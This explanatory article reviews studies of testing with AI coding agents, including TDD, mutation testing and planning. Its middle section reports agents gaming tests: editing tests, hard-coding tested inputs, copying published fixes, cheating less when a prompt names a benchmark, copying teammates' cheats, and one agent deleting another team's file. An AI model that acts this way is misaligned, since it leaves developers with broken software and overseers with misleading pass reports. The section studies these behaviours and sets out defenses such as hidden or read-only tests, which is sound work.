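Luu reports in a follow-up, *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, that the new model passed all the hidden Zstd tests in over 99% of runs at medium effort, compared with about 63% for its predecessor. That left almost no room for a testing technique to improve the pass rate.

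Luu therefore moved to a harder task, implementing the document converter Pandoc, with 25 runs per condition. This time many techniques beat the prompt without added instructions, but TDD "once again underperformed". Agents could run some of the tests while others stayed hidden, and TDD runs did worse on the hidden tests relative to their scores on the visible ones. One possible reason is that many small tests tie the code to particular cases. But if small tests were to blame, agents that used Rust's built-in test framework should have shown the same weakness, and they did not. The results are still very uncertain after about $90,000 of model use, and Luu acknowledges that the runs without added instructions may have been unlucky.

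### Advice compared with a list of tests to run

A developer who asks for TDD often wants to prevent regressions. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) compared TDD advice with a tool that analyzes a Python project and writes a text file mapping each source file to the tests that probably depend on it. After an edit, the agent looks up the file it changed, runs the tests listed for it and fixes what broke. In the shop, a change to the shipping fee might lead the agent to run the invoice tests as well as the checkout tests.

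One study tested three setups on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, using Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open-weight model, in a compressed form that runs on consumer hardware.

| | No added instructions | TDD instructions | TDD instructions and map of affected tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues solved | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| Issues with a submitted patch | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Previously passing tests that broke | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
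| The same, leaving out five issues with severe regressions | 1.8% | 1.6% | 1.7% |

Taken at face value, the results show that TDD advice alone increased regressions by more than half, and that adding the map cut them to well below the original level. Neither helped the agent solve more issues.

However, a few issues account for most of the difference. A patch that stops a whole group of tests from running can break hundreds at once. With the TDD instructions, four such patches caused 683 of the 799 broken tests. On two of these four issues, the agent without added instructions had submitted no patch, so it could not have broken any tests.

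The last row of the table leaves out the five issues that Alonso and colleagues list as examples of severe regressions. Without them, the three rates are almost equal, so the result depends on 5 issues out of 100. Removing the worst cases afterwards is not a fair measure of harm, because these are exactly the cases a developer cares about. The share of patches that broke at least one test also hardly differed, at 30%, 33% and 33%, and the researchers ran no significance tests.

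Alonso and colleagues suspect that the long TDD instructions took up space the small model needed for the project's code and encouraged more ambitious changes. They note that the strongest models may not react this way. In later tuning, the most helpful change was replacing 107 lines of detailed TDD steps with 20 lines that told the agent to fix the bug, look up the related tests and run them. With the short skill and the map, a second small model solved 8 of 25 issues, up from 6. Both results suggest that telling an agent which tests to run helps, but the samples are too small to show how much.

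### Two skills with opposite results

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind TDFlow) tested 49 public skills by running Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same tasks with and without each skill. A general TDD skill raised the number of passes by one task, from three to four out of 14 (21.4% to 28.6%), while a TDD skill for the Java framework Spring Boot lowered it by one task, from eight to seven out of 10 (80% to 70%).

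The researchers later expanded the benchmark to 98 skills and four combinations of agent and model, and measured the average share of checks that each solution passed. With Claude Code and Haiku 4.5, both effects reversed. The general skill now lowered the result by 3.4 points, and the Spring Boot skill raised it by 0.4. Averaged over all four combinations, the effects were +2.1 and −4.0 points, neither statistically significant. The original figures are therefore very little evidence that TDD helps or hurts.

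A skill for Vitest, a JavaScript testing tool, raised the result for Codex with GPT-5.4-mini by 41 points because it led the agent to run tests it had often skipped. Without the skill, the agent installed the missing test software in only four of ten tasks and submitted the rest without running the project's tests. With it, the agent installed the software and ran the tests in all ten. The other three combinations of agent and model already installed the software in at least nine tasks without the skill, and they gained no consistent benefit from it.

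### An agent built around test-first work

*TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results for a test-first procedure. Its harness makes the agent submit tests before it writes any code. The harness then runs the tests, and the agent may revise the code, the tests or both, for up to ten rounds. The 455 tasks came from RepoEval, a benchmark in which the agent fills in a missing function in an existing Python project. The agent succeeds if its code passes the project's own tests, which it cannot see.

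TDD-Agent beat mini-SWE-agent with all three models. The pass rate rose from 61.3% to 78.2% with GPT-5-mini, from 84.2% to 90.8% with DeepSeek-V3.2, and from 53.0% to 59.3% with Qwen3-Coder 30B.

Yu and colleagues then removed parts of the procedure to see what produced the gain. Compared with writing the function directly, writing tests and then code in a single round added only about 1.5 to 3 percentage points, while the full procedure added about 6 to 17. Repeated revision without tests added 1 to 8 points, and for two of the three models it worked better than revising the code against tests the agent couldn't change. Most of the benefit came from revising tests and code together, when the agent corrected wrong expectations in its tests and added missing cases.

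None of these variants wrote the code first and then revised code and tests with the same freedom, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the order. Another experiment in the paper, on short programming problems, doesn't isolate it either, because it compares tests with no tests. Removing the request to write tests first lowered the success rate there by 0.6 to 1.7 points. Some of the advantage over mini-SWE-agent also came from something other than writing tests. With GPT-5-mini, the version that wrote no tests already solved 68.4%, about 7 points more than mini-SWE-agent.

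### Why the results differ

In their survey, Liang and colleagues treat the availability of tests, the tests' validity and the agent's use of the feedback as separate properties. Experiments like these vary all three at once, and the survey does not average their results into one effect of TDD.

TDFlow solved 94.3% of the issues with human-written tests but only 68.0% with generated ones. TDD-Agent could correct its tests, but it had no outside source for the expected answers, and most of its failed solutions passed its own tests. If an agent misreads the 50-euro rule and makes the same mistake in its test and its code, ten rounds of revision don't help.

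**Task size.** TDD-Agent filled in single functions whose place in the project was already fixed, so it had few design decisions to make. Böckeler's and Luu's agents wrote whole programs, where an early decision can cause problems much later. This may be why a test-first procedure looked better on RepoEval, but no study has varied task size while keeping everything else the same. Böckeler used three sizes and saw no clear trend, but ran only one batch each for the smallest and the largest.

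Long instructions are a bigger burden for a small model with a short context window, as in the TDAD experiment. In the TDD-Agent experiment, GPT-5-mini ran at its lowest reasoning setting, so writing tests may have made it think through cases that a higher setting would have covered anyway. But a weak model can't fully explain poor TDD results. Luu found that GPT-6 Astra used testing techniques more competently than its predecessor, and TDD still did worse than no instruction on the Pandoc task.

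**Extra computation** may explain part of TDD-Agent's advantage. An agent that runs its code ten times has more chances to find a mistake than one that runs it twice, whatever order it works in. With GPT-5-mini, TDD-Agent made nearly twice as many model calls as mini-SWE-agent and read about a third more input. But with DeepSeek-V3.2, calls and input were nearly the same and TDD-Agent still did better, so computation doesn't explain everything. Böckeler's TDD runs used several times as many tokens without a visible gain. A fair test of working tests-first would give both agents the same budget and let the one without TDD use what remains to review and test its finished code.

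Yu and colleagues built the tests-first order into their harness, while Böckeler and Luu asked for it in the prompt. Böckeler revised her prompt until most of her TDD runs came close to following the red, green and refactor cycle, but none followed it perfectly. Her results and Luu's therefore measure the effect of asking an agent for TDD. They are weaker evidence about agents that complete every step of the cycle.

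## Can an agent pass the tests without doing the task?

Yes, and it can happen in two ways. The tests may be too weak to reveal a fault, so an agent that worked honestly passes them with a faulty program. Or the agent may satisfy the tests while ignoring the requirement. Researchers call this second case cheating or reward hacking, after the reward a model earns in training. The test report shows the same pass in both cases.

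*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 tasks from real software projects. In 34 tasks, the main defect was that the tests left part of the change unchecked or checked incidental details. One task called for a cache, which keeps results ready for reuse, but its tests covered only the error cases, so a cache that never stored anything would pass. A leading model had also copied the published solution from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, it solved only 237 of those 351. The copying made the model look more capable than it was, although a developer at work may be glad of an agent that finds an existing fix.

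### Tests that miss a fault

Suppose the shop has two tests for the new rule, one for an order of 30 euros and one for an order of 80:

```python
def test_small_order_pays_shipping():
    assert shipping_fee(3000) == 490

def test_large_order_ships_free():
    assert shipping_fee(8000) == 0
```

Together, the two tests run every line of the function, so coverage is 100%. If the agent writes `total_cents > 5000` where the owner wanted `total_cents >= 5000`, both tests still pass. The correct and faulty programs give different answers only at exactly 5000 cents, an amount neither test uses. A test at 5000 would fail, because the faulty function returns 490 instead of 0.

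Mutation testing is a systematic way to find such gaps. A tool makes one small change to the code, runs the tests, undoes the change and tries the next one. The tests detect a change if at least one of them fails. The mutation score is the share of changes the tests detect, excluding changes that do not alter behavior. The table applies this method to six changes in the correct function.

| Deliberate change | Tests at 3000 and 8000 | Test at 5000 added | Test at 4999 added too |
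|---|---|---|---|
| `>= 5000` becomes `> 5000` | missed | detected | detected |
| `>= 5000` becomes `>= 4999` | missed | missed | detected |
| `>= 5000` becomes `< 5000` | detected | detected | detected |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | detected | detected | detected |
| `return 490` becomes `return 0` | detected | detected | detected |
| `>= 5000` becomes `> 4999` | not counted | not counted | not counted |
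| **Mutation score** | 3 of 5 (60%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |

The last change doesn't count because the shop uses whole cents, so "more than 4999" means the same as "at least 5000". No tool can recognize every harmless change of this kind, so someone may have to check the changes that the tests miss. The method is also slow on a large project because the tests have to run again for each change.

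A perfect mutation-testing score doesn't show that the program is right. If the agent forgot the discount rule, the tool has no line to change, so the omission doesn't lower the score. A circular test, whose expected answer comes from the faulty code, can even raise the score, because it fails whenever the tool changes the boundary, including when the change corrects it.

### Checking a rule on random inputs

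Property-based testing covers more inputs with a single test. The developer states a general rule, and a tool generates random inputs and looks for one that breaks it. With Hypothesis, a Python library for this, the shop's rule could look like this:

```python
@given(st.integers(min_value=0, max_value=20000))
def test_free_shipping_rule(total_cents):
    expected = 0 if total_cents >= 5000 else 490
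    assert shipping_fee(total_cents) == expected
```

Code written to fit only the amounts 3000 and 8000 will almost certainly fail this test, because the agent can't know which amounts come next. The boundary fault is harder to find. A tool that drew 100 amounts evenly from this range would have only a 0.5% chance of hitting exactly 5000. Drawing them from 4990 to 5010 would raise the chance to about 99%, but a developer who picks that range already suspects the boundary. Many tools pick the ends of a range more often than other values, so it helps to make 5000 an endpoint.

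The test above also nearly repeats the function, so an agent can write the same misreading into both. A looser rule, such as that the fee never rises when the order total does, is harder to get wrong, but it can't catch a mix-up between `>` and `>=` because both satisfy it. Luu's agents often applied testing techniques superficially, so developers probably gain more by writing the rule themselves than by asking the agent for property-based tests.

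### Agents that fit the tests

An agent can cheat by writing code that recognizes the tested inputs or by weakening a test until the existing code passes. Such cases are hard to count because a shortcut can look like an ordinary solution until someone reads it closely.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by making the tests impossible to pass honestly. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, and changed the tests to contradict the task descriptions. In one version, they changed a single expected answer, as if the shop's test required 4.90 for a 50-euro order. In the other, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They instructed the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed had broken its instructions.

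GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the short problems with one altered answer. Project size may not be the only reason for this difference, because the agents also had more tools on the SWE-bench tasks. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 also used other methods, such as treating the tested inputs as special cases.

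These rates describe what agents do when they can't succeed honestly, a much harsher situation than most daily work. Newer models still cheat in that situation. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively.

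The best current models cheat much less in a broader test from December 2026. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, reports a cheating rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7 from the same test.

These rates measure cheating on what Gray Swan calls "ordinary tasks", not the gaming of software tests, and its definition of cheating includes crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent whose job was to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a file that another team was still using. The figures are also imprecise. If each scenario ran five times, as Faisal's description suggests, a model had 125 runs, and 0.8% is a single run. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored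 4.1%, the interval is 1.2% to 7.8%.

The same models cheat at different rates in other scenarios. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5 on a benchmark that tempts agents to cheat. In one environment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. peralice calls the results "very tentative". If the model can also recognize a benchmark without such a hint, published rates will understate how often it cheats in real work.

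### Larger programs, larger gaps

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 coding tasks that agents could solve honestly, from building a small file parser to building an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked the same features in combination. In the shop, visible tests might cover free shipping, discounts and gift-wrapping one at a time, and a hidden test would place an order that involves all three.

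Nearly all agents passed nearly all the visible tests. With Claude Code, the pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. This gap tended to be larger for weaker models and for larger programs. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized answers to the tests, which is plainly cheating. But an honest agent can also build features that work separately and fail together, as human programmers often do. The gap is therefore better evidence of weak feature-by-feature tests than of dishonest agents.

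User complaints can't supply the missing rate either, because developers can report only the shortcuts they notice. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model labeled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. NIST, the American standards institute, found cheating in old records of agent evaluations, but warns that its figures include only what its search tool detected. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tries to solve the detection problem by planting shortcuts in terminal and coding tasks, so that software can reliably detect when an agent uses one.

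### Keeping tests out of the agent's reach

An agent can't tailor its code to a test it never sees. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell to nearly zero. The agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks, presumably because they no longer had feedback from the tests. A developer can keep most of that feedback by showing the agent some tests and holding back the rest until the end. The shop's owner might hold back the order of exactly 50 euros and the discounted basket with gift-wrapping.

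Held-out tests lose their value as the agent learns about them. If the developer pastes every failure into the conversation, the agent can fit its code to those cases too. Cuadron and Gupta limited this in their repair experiment by telling the agent only that verification had failed, which made the tests harder to fit but also left the agent with less information for repairing the code.

Hidden tests can also be wrong. In 141 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the main defect was that the hidden tests required something that wasn't in the instruction, so they could reject a reasonable solution. To check a repaired instruction, Dan and colleagues gave it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, and kept the repair only if that engineer's program passed.

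An agent that can read the test files but not edit them still gets feedback from the tests. In the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, read-only test files brought performance on ordinary tasks back up and worked particularly well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by changing tests. They don't prevent an agent from writing code that works only for the tested inputs.

Telling an agent in the prompt not to edit the tests is weak protection. Dan and colleagues replaced that instruction with a step that restores the test files before grading. They also began to grade each solution in a fresh copy of the environment, because some agents had altered installed software outside the project's code. In daily work, a hook can block edits to the tests.

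Strict protection of the tests gets in the way when the requirement changes. If the owner raises the threshold to 60 euros, the test at 5000 cents has to change too, and an agent that isn't allowed to edit it can't finish the job until someone approves the edit.

### Reviewing changes to tests

Reviewing test changes separately from other changes is often quick, because a deleted test, a new expected value or a looser comparison shows up in a few lines. But an agent that fits its code to the tests may leave the test files untouched, and a reviewer who reads only those files will miss it.

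Careful review takes time. For SWE-Bench Pro, 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging suspected defects in 200 tasks, about two hours per task. Language models can do some of the reviewing, but not reliably. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, the models detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where a change can span several files.

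Agents also need a way to tell reviewers when they think a test is wrong. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by asking for human intervention. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, this lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while slightly reducing ordinary performance. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. This option is more useful when tests are protected, because the agent can then neither satisfy a wrong test nor correct it.

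### When passing is the only goal

If the agent's only goal is to pass the tests, an honest fix and a shortcut both achieve it. After several honest attempts have failed, a shortcut may be the easiest way left to finish. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing up to ten submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on the tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. Allowing more submissions is probably still worthwhile for a project whose tests are mostly right, since the extra cheating occurred on tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating.

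The gap in *SpecBench* also persisted through repeated rounds of revision, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents kept adding fixes for single features without improving the structure those features share. The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so a developer who writes a few tests per feature checks a shrinking share of what can go wrong.

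Changing the goal stated in the prompt can reduce cheating, but the wording matters. Zhong and colleagues tried one prompt that told agents to follow the specification "and pass all tests", and another that left those words out. With either prompt, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the short problems with contradictory tests. A stricter prompt, which told them to stop and explain if a test was wrong, lowered the rates to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, the stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

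Agents working together can also pick up shortcuts from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted. In the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything, 33% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". Removing a rejected shortcut from the files that the next agent reads may therefore be safer than leaving it there with a warning.

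### What imperfect tests still catch

A test can miss many faults and still be worth running. The shop's tests at 3000 and 8000 cents detected three of the five faults in the table, including one that would have charged for shipping on large orders and shipped small ones free. Even the weak sets of three tests in *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* caught more than half of the faulty programs. An agent that has made an honest mistake can use a failing test to correct it.

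A strong model can also usually pass without cheating when the task is possible and the tests are fair. After Dan and colleagues repaired or removed the defective tasks, blocked internet access and moved grading to a clean environment, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. When such a model writes a wrong program that passes, the cause is more likely to be a missing test than a deliberate shortcut, so testing an order of exactly 50 euros is a better use of the owner's time than searching the code for tricks. If the model cheats in half of Gray Swan's runs, the owner needs to do both.

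## What does agreeing on a plan before coding change?

Even a perfect set of tests for `shipping_fee` leaves one question about the shop open. Suppose a customer buys goods for 55 euros and uses a coupon worth 10 euros. If the 50-euro limit applies before the discount, the order ships free and the customer pays 45.00 euros. If it applies after the discount, the order counts as 45 euros and the customer pays 49.90. The function works correctly either way. The difference lies in the amount that the checkout passes to it:

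```python
# The limit applies before the discount
total = subtotal - discount + shipping_fee(subtotal)

# The limit applies after the discount
total = subtotal - discount + shipping_fee(subtotal - discount)
```

An agent that starts coding right away has to choose one of these lines, and nothing marks the choice as a business decision. The owner wants the limit to apply after the discount. If the agent applies it before, the owner may not find out until somebody adds up the postage that customers should have paid. A plan states the choice in a sentence, such as "An order ships free if it comes to 50 euros or more after coupons", which the owner can check or correct without reading any code.

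This works only if the plan is specific enough. If the plan is only for the checkout to "pass the order total to the fee function", the owner will probably approve it, and the agent will still choose between the two lines on its own.

### From exploring to comparing

Anthropic divides planned work into exploring, planning, implementing and committing. The first two phases take place in plan mode, where the agent can read the project and answer questions but can't change files.

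While exploring the shop's code, the agent might find that the invoice works out the fee separately and that express delivery uses the same function. It then drafts a plan. This one uses the headings of a sample in Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson for engineering teams:

```markdown
# Plan: free shipping from 50 euros

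## Files that change
shipping.py, checkout.py, invoice.py, test_shipping.py

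## Order of work
1. Add the 50-euro limit to shipping_fee.
2. Have checkout and invoice pass it the order value before coupons.

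## Risks
Express delivery uses the same function and would also become free.

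## Proof
An order of 50.00 ships free. An order of 49.99 pays 4.90.
```

The owner changes "before" to "after" in the second step and decides that express delivery should still cost money. They also add the 55-euro order with the coupon to the proof, with an expected fee of 4.90 euros. That line can later become a test whose expected result came from a person.

The lesson advises engineers to ask, before they accept a plan, what the change could break, which step is riskiest and which alternatives the agent rejected. They should keep revising the plan until someone who never saw the conversation could build the change from it alone. Once they approve it, the agent may edit files. The approved plan goes into a commit so a reviewer can compare the finished change with it. If the agent has to depart from the plan, it should update the plan in the same commit.

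A second agent can make the comparison. Anthropic suggests giving it a fresh context window with only the changed lines, the plan and a description of what counts as a problem. This reviewer could notice that the invoice still charges 4.90 on large orders. But an agent asked to find gaps usually reports some even when the work is sound, so Anthropic advises limiting it to gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

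Agents often plan without being told to, as Böckeler's did when they weren't using TDD. A written plan may therefore do more to show the owner the agent's thinking than to change it.

### Interviews and written specifications

To correct a plan, the owner has to notice what is missing from it. For larger features, Anthropic recommends having the agent interview the owner first. The owner gives a short description, and the agent asks about technical choices, edge cases and tradeoffs until it can write a specification, a description of what the software should do. For the shop, it might ask whether a coupon can bring an order below the 50-euro limit, or whether gift-wrapping counts towards it.

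A fresh session then builds the feature from the specification. Its context window contains the owner's decisions but not the discussion that led to them, so there is more room for code and the model is less likely to be confused by abandoned ideas. But anything the owner said that the agent didn't write down is lost. Anthropic therefore favors specifications that list the affected files and interfaces, say what the agent should not build, and end with a check of the whole feature. In the shop, that check could mean placing the 55-euro order with the coupon and reading the amount on the invoice.

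The agent will ask only about details it recognizes as undecided. If it assumes "order total" means the amount before coupons, it won't ask which amount the user meant. Some harnesses skip the questions and have a separate planner agent expand a short request into a specification, which leaves even more unstated details for a model to decide.

### Why a plan is cheaper to correct than code

The owner fixed the draft plan by changing one word. If the agent had already built the wrong version, the checkout and the invoice would need changes. The tests would need changes too, because an agent that misunderstood the rule would probably have written a test that expects free shipping for the 55-euro order. Someone would also have to review the change again.

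A failed attempt also leaves the wrong code and the reasoning behind it in the context window, and each correction adds to the clutter. After two failed corrections of the same problem, Anthropic recommends starting a new session with a better prompt.

Coding agents partly weaken the argument that planning avoids wasted work, because they write code so quickly that throwing it away loses less time than when a person had spent a day on it. Claude Code also saves the state of a file before editing it, and Anthropic suggests trying something risky and going back if it fails, instead of planning every move carefully.

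But going back helps only if someone notices the failure. The coupon error could easily go unnoticed because the tests of `shipping_fee` all pass, and Cuadron and Gupta's agents failed more often when they built on such a mistake. Planning probably helps most with mistakes of this kind, and only a little with errors that a test would reveal within seconds.

Nobody seems to have directly measured how much work agreeing on a plan before coding saves. In its lesson on plan mode, Anthropic suggests that teams track how many changes they can merge after the first attempt and how many rounds of rework each change needs, but it gives no results.

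### Do agents follow the plan?

The harness enforces plan mode until a person approves the plan. After that, the plan is only text in the context window, where file contents, error messages and the agent's own earlier reasoning also influence what the agent does. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely agents follow a plan and what happens when the plan changes.

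The researchers analyzed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a harness for fixing GitHub issues, with GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. All four models are older and weaker than today's best. The researchers ran the main experiment on 497 issues from SWE-bench Verified and repeated it on the Python issues in SWE-bench Pro.

SWE-agent's standard plan has four phases. The agent navigates to the relevant code, reproduces the bug with a new failing test, patches the code, and validates the patch by running the new tests and perhaps writing more. The plan is the same for every issue, and no person corrects it. The experiment measures the effect of a prescribed workflow, which is only part of what agreeing on a plan involves. It can't show whether settling the coupon question in advance leads to better code.

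#### The compliance score

Liu and colleagues score each run on three measures:

- **Phase compliance** is the share of the planned phases that occur at least once.
- **Order compliance** looks at when each phase first occurs. It is the largest number of phases that appear in the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- **Phase fidelity** is the number of planned phases divided by that number plus the number of unplanned kinds of phase in the run.

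The overall score is the cube root of the three multiplied together, and 1 means perfect compliance.

Suppose an agent fixes the coupon bug in the shop. It reads the checkout code, edits it, writes and runs a new test, and then runs the project's existing tests. It has navigated, patched and validated but never reproduced the bug, so phase compliance is 3/4. Those three phases came in the planned order, so order compliance is also 3/4. Running the existing tests is a fifth kind of phase that wasn't in the plan, so phase fidelity is 4/5. The overall score is the cube root of 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.8, or about 0.77.

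The example also shows the limits of the score. The skipped phase counts against the agent twice, and running the existing tests lowers the score even though it is good practice, as the researchers point out. The score also doesn't measure how well the agent carried out a phase, so a useless reproduction test counts as much as a good one.

With the standard plan, Devstral-small followed the four phases closely but added many other actions. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but often skipped or reordered phases. DeepSeek-R1 complied least. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction test on easy issues and followed the plan more closely on hard ones.

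For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, solved issues had significantly higher plan-compliance scores than unsolved ones. DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear difference. For GPT-5 mini, unsolved issues scored slightly higher, probably because that model followed the plan more closely when an issue was hard. Comparing solved and unsolved issues therefore can't show whether following the plan helped, and changing the plan is a better test.

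#### What happened when the plan changed

| Plan given to the agent | Issues solved, compared with the standard plan |
|---|---|
| No plan | Fewer with all four models; a small drop for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, a large one for DeepSeek-R1 |
| No reproduction phase | Fewer with all four models, with the largest drop for DeepSeek-R1 |
| No validation phase | Far fewer for GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer for DeepSeek-V3 |
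| Existing tests run at the start and the end | Almost the same for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, clearly fewer for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Summary of the changes added at the end | Almost the same, except for a large drop with DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch before the reproduction test | Moderately fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, about the same for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | More |

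The models that performed almost as well without a plan already took steps much like those in the standard plan. Without it, the two DeepSeek models mostly went straight from reading the code to patching it, and their performance dropped more. They had followed the plan poorly when given it, so even a loosely followed plan can apparently keep an agent from stopping too soon.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a poor plan does more harm than no plan. For example, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small wrote reproduction tests more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only that phase. They seem to have treated the omission as an instruction to skip the tests. If the shop's plan lists the checkout but omits the invoice, an agent that might have found the invoice by itself may leave it alone.

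The conclusion is weaker for DeepSeek-R1. It wrote malformed tool calls in 349 cases with the plan that lacked a reproduction phase and in 413 with the plan that added a summary. A summary at the end seems unlikely to make the task itself harder, so these failures probably reflect the model's trouble with the harness more than the effect of planning.

An extra phase can also do harm if it comes early. Starting with the existing tests produced long output that seems to have diverted DeepSeek-V3 from the bug to problems with the test environment. The summary at the end had little effect on the three models that could still use their tools.

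Moving the reproduction test after the patch also checks, on a small scale, whether the order of testing matters. DeepSeek-V3 solved 191 issues with the standard order and 196 with the patch first, but the difference disappeared among issues with stable results. Devstral-small solved fewer issues with the changed plan, but it mostly still wrote the test first, so testing later can't explain the lower result. These results add little to the case for writing tests first.

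Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and raised the number of solved issues. This is also the easiest of these results to apply, since a developer can set the harness to reinsert the approved plan as the session grows.

Small differences in this experiment mean little, because the same agent with the same plan often got different results. Over three runs with the standard plan, the number of issues solved in some runs but not others ranged from 96 (GPT-5 mini) to 210 (DeepSeek-R1) out of 497. On SWE-bench Pro, where the issues are harder and the models have probably seen fewer of the solutions in training, compliance with the plan was 13% lower on average. Agents gave up on reproduction tests early and relied more on the project's existing tests.

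#### Plans for a particular task

*From Plan to Action* gave every issue the same plan. In *Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement* (2025), the agent writes a plan for each issue. It first tries to fix the issue, then condenses that attempt into a short plan with the main steps, the reasons for them and the shortcomings, and tries again with the plan in its context. This raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved with several models.

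The result suggests that a plan improves when the agent knows the code well, although a second attempt might help even without a plan, and no person reviews anything between the two attempts. The first attempt also goes further than plan mode allows, since the agent edits files and runs them. Some questions may come up only then, for example when the agent discovers that the checkout and the invoice round discounts differently. A developer could get the same benefit by letting the agent build a throwaway version before they agree on the plan.

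### Plans in open-source projects

Few teams publish the plans their agents work from. Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 36,710 GitHub projects for plan files in folders associated with Claude Code, Gemini and the code editor Cursor. They found 85 files in ten projects. One Salesforce project accounted for 66 of them, and a single developer contributed 67.

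The plans averaged 876 words, and the longest had 5,227. Implementation steps appeared in 54 plans, the files or places to change in 46, and testing or validation in 40. The researchers suggest that a plan missing any one of these three is probably too vague to guide an agent. More than half of the plans had no section on testing, so they fell short of that standard.

None of the plans served mainly to clarify requirements, which the shop's plan had to do for the coupon. Each plan got only one label for its purpose, so some may also have clarified requirements, and 21 files had a section on design constraints and decisions. Still, most seem to have been instructions for tasks whose goal was already clear, such as moving a project to a new tool or tidying its code.

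Only seven of the files changed after their first commit. Either the agents kept to the plan in nearly every case or the developers rarely updated it. *From Plan to Action* makes the first explanation seem unlikely. A reviewer who compares the finished code with an outdated plan may find differences that everyone had already agreed to.

So many of the files come from one developer that the collection can't represent how people in general plan with agents. Most plans probably stay on the developer's computer or in the conversation. Abubakar and colleagues call the effect of plan files on results the most pressing open question. They propose comparing changes made with and without a plan by how quickly they get merged and how often developers later revert them.

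### Who makes the decisions?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is the largest study of how people and agents divide this work, covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The study used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the person or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done, while execution decisions were about which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

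On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude made the other 30% or so of the planning decisions, and the coupon question could easily have been among them. These figures don't measure how many of Claude's planning decisions people knew about.

The study also rated each person's expertise in the task, which is different from programming skill. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert.

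| | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Success with hard evidence, such as passing tests or a commit | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Gave up after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the difference is between novices and intermediate users, and deep expertise adds little. This fits the idea that a person contributes most by knowing what the software should do, but it is only a correlation. Although Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad occupation, experts may still have chosen clearer tasks within those groups.

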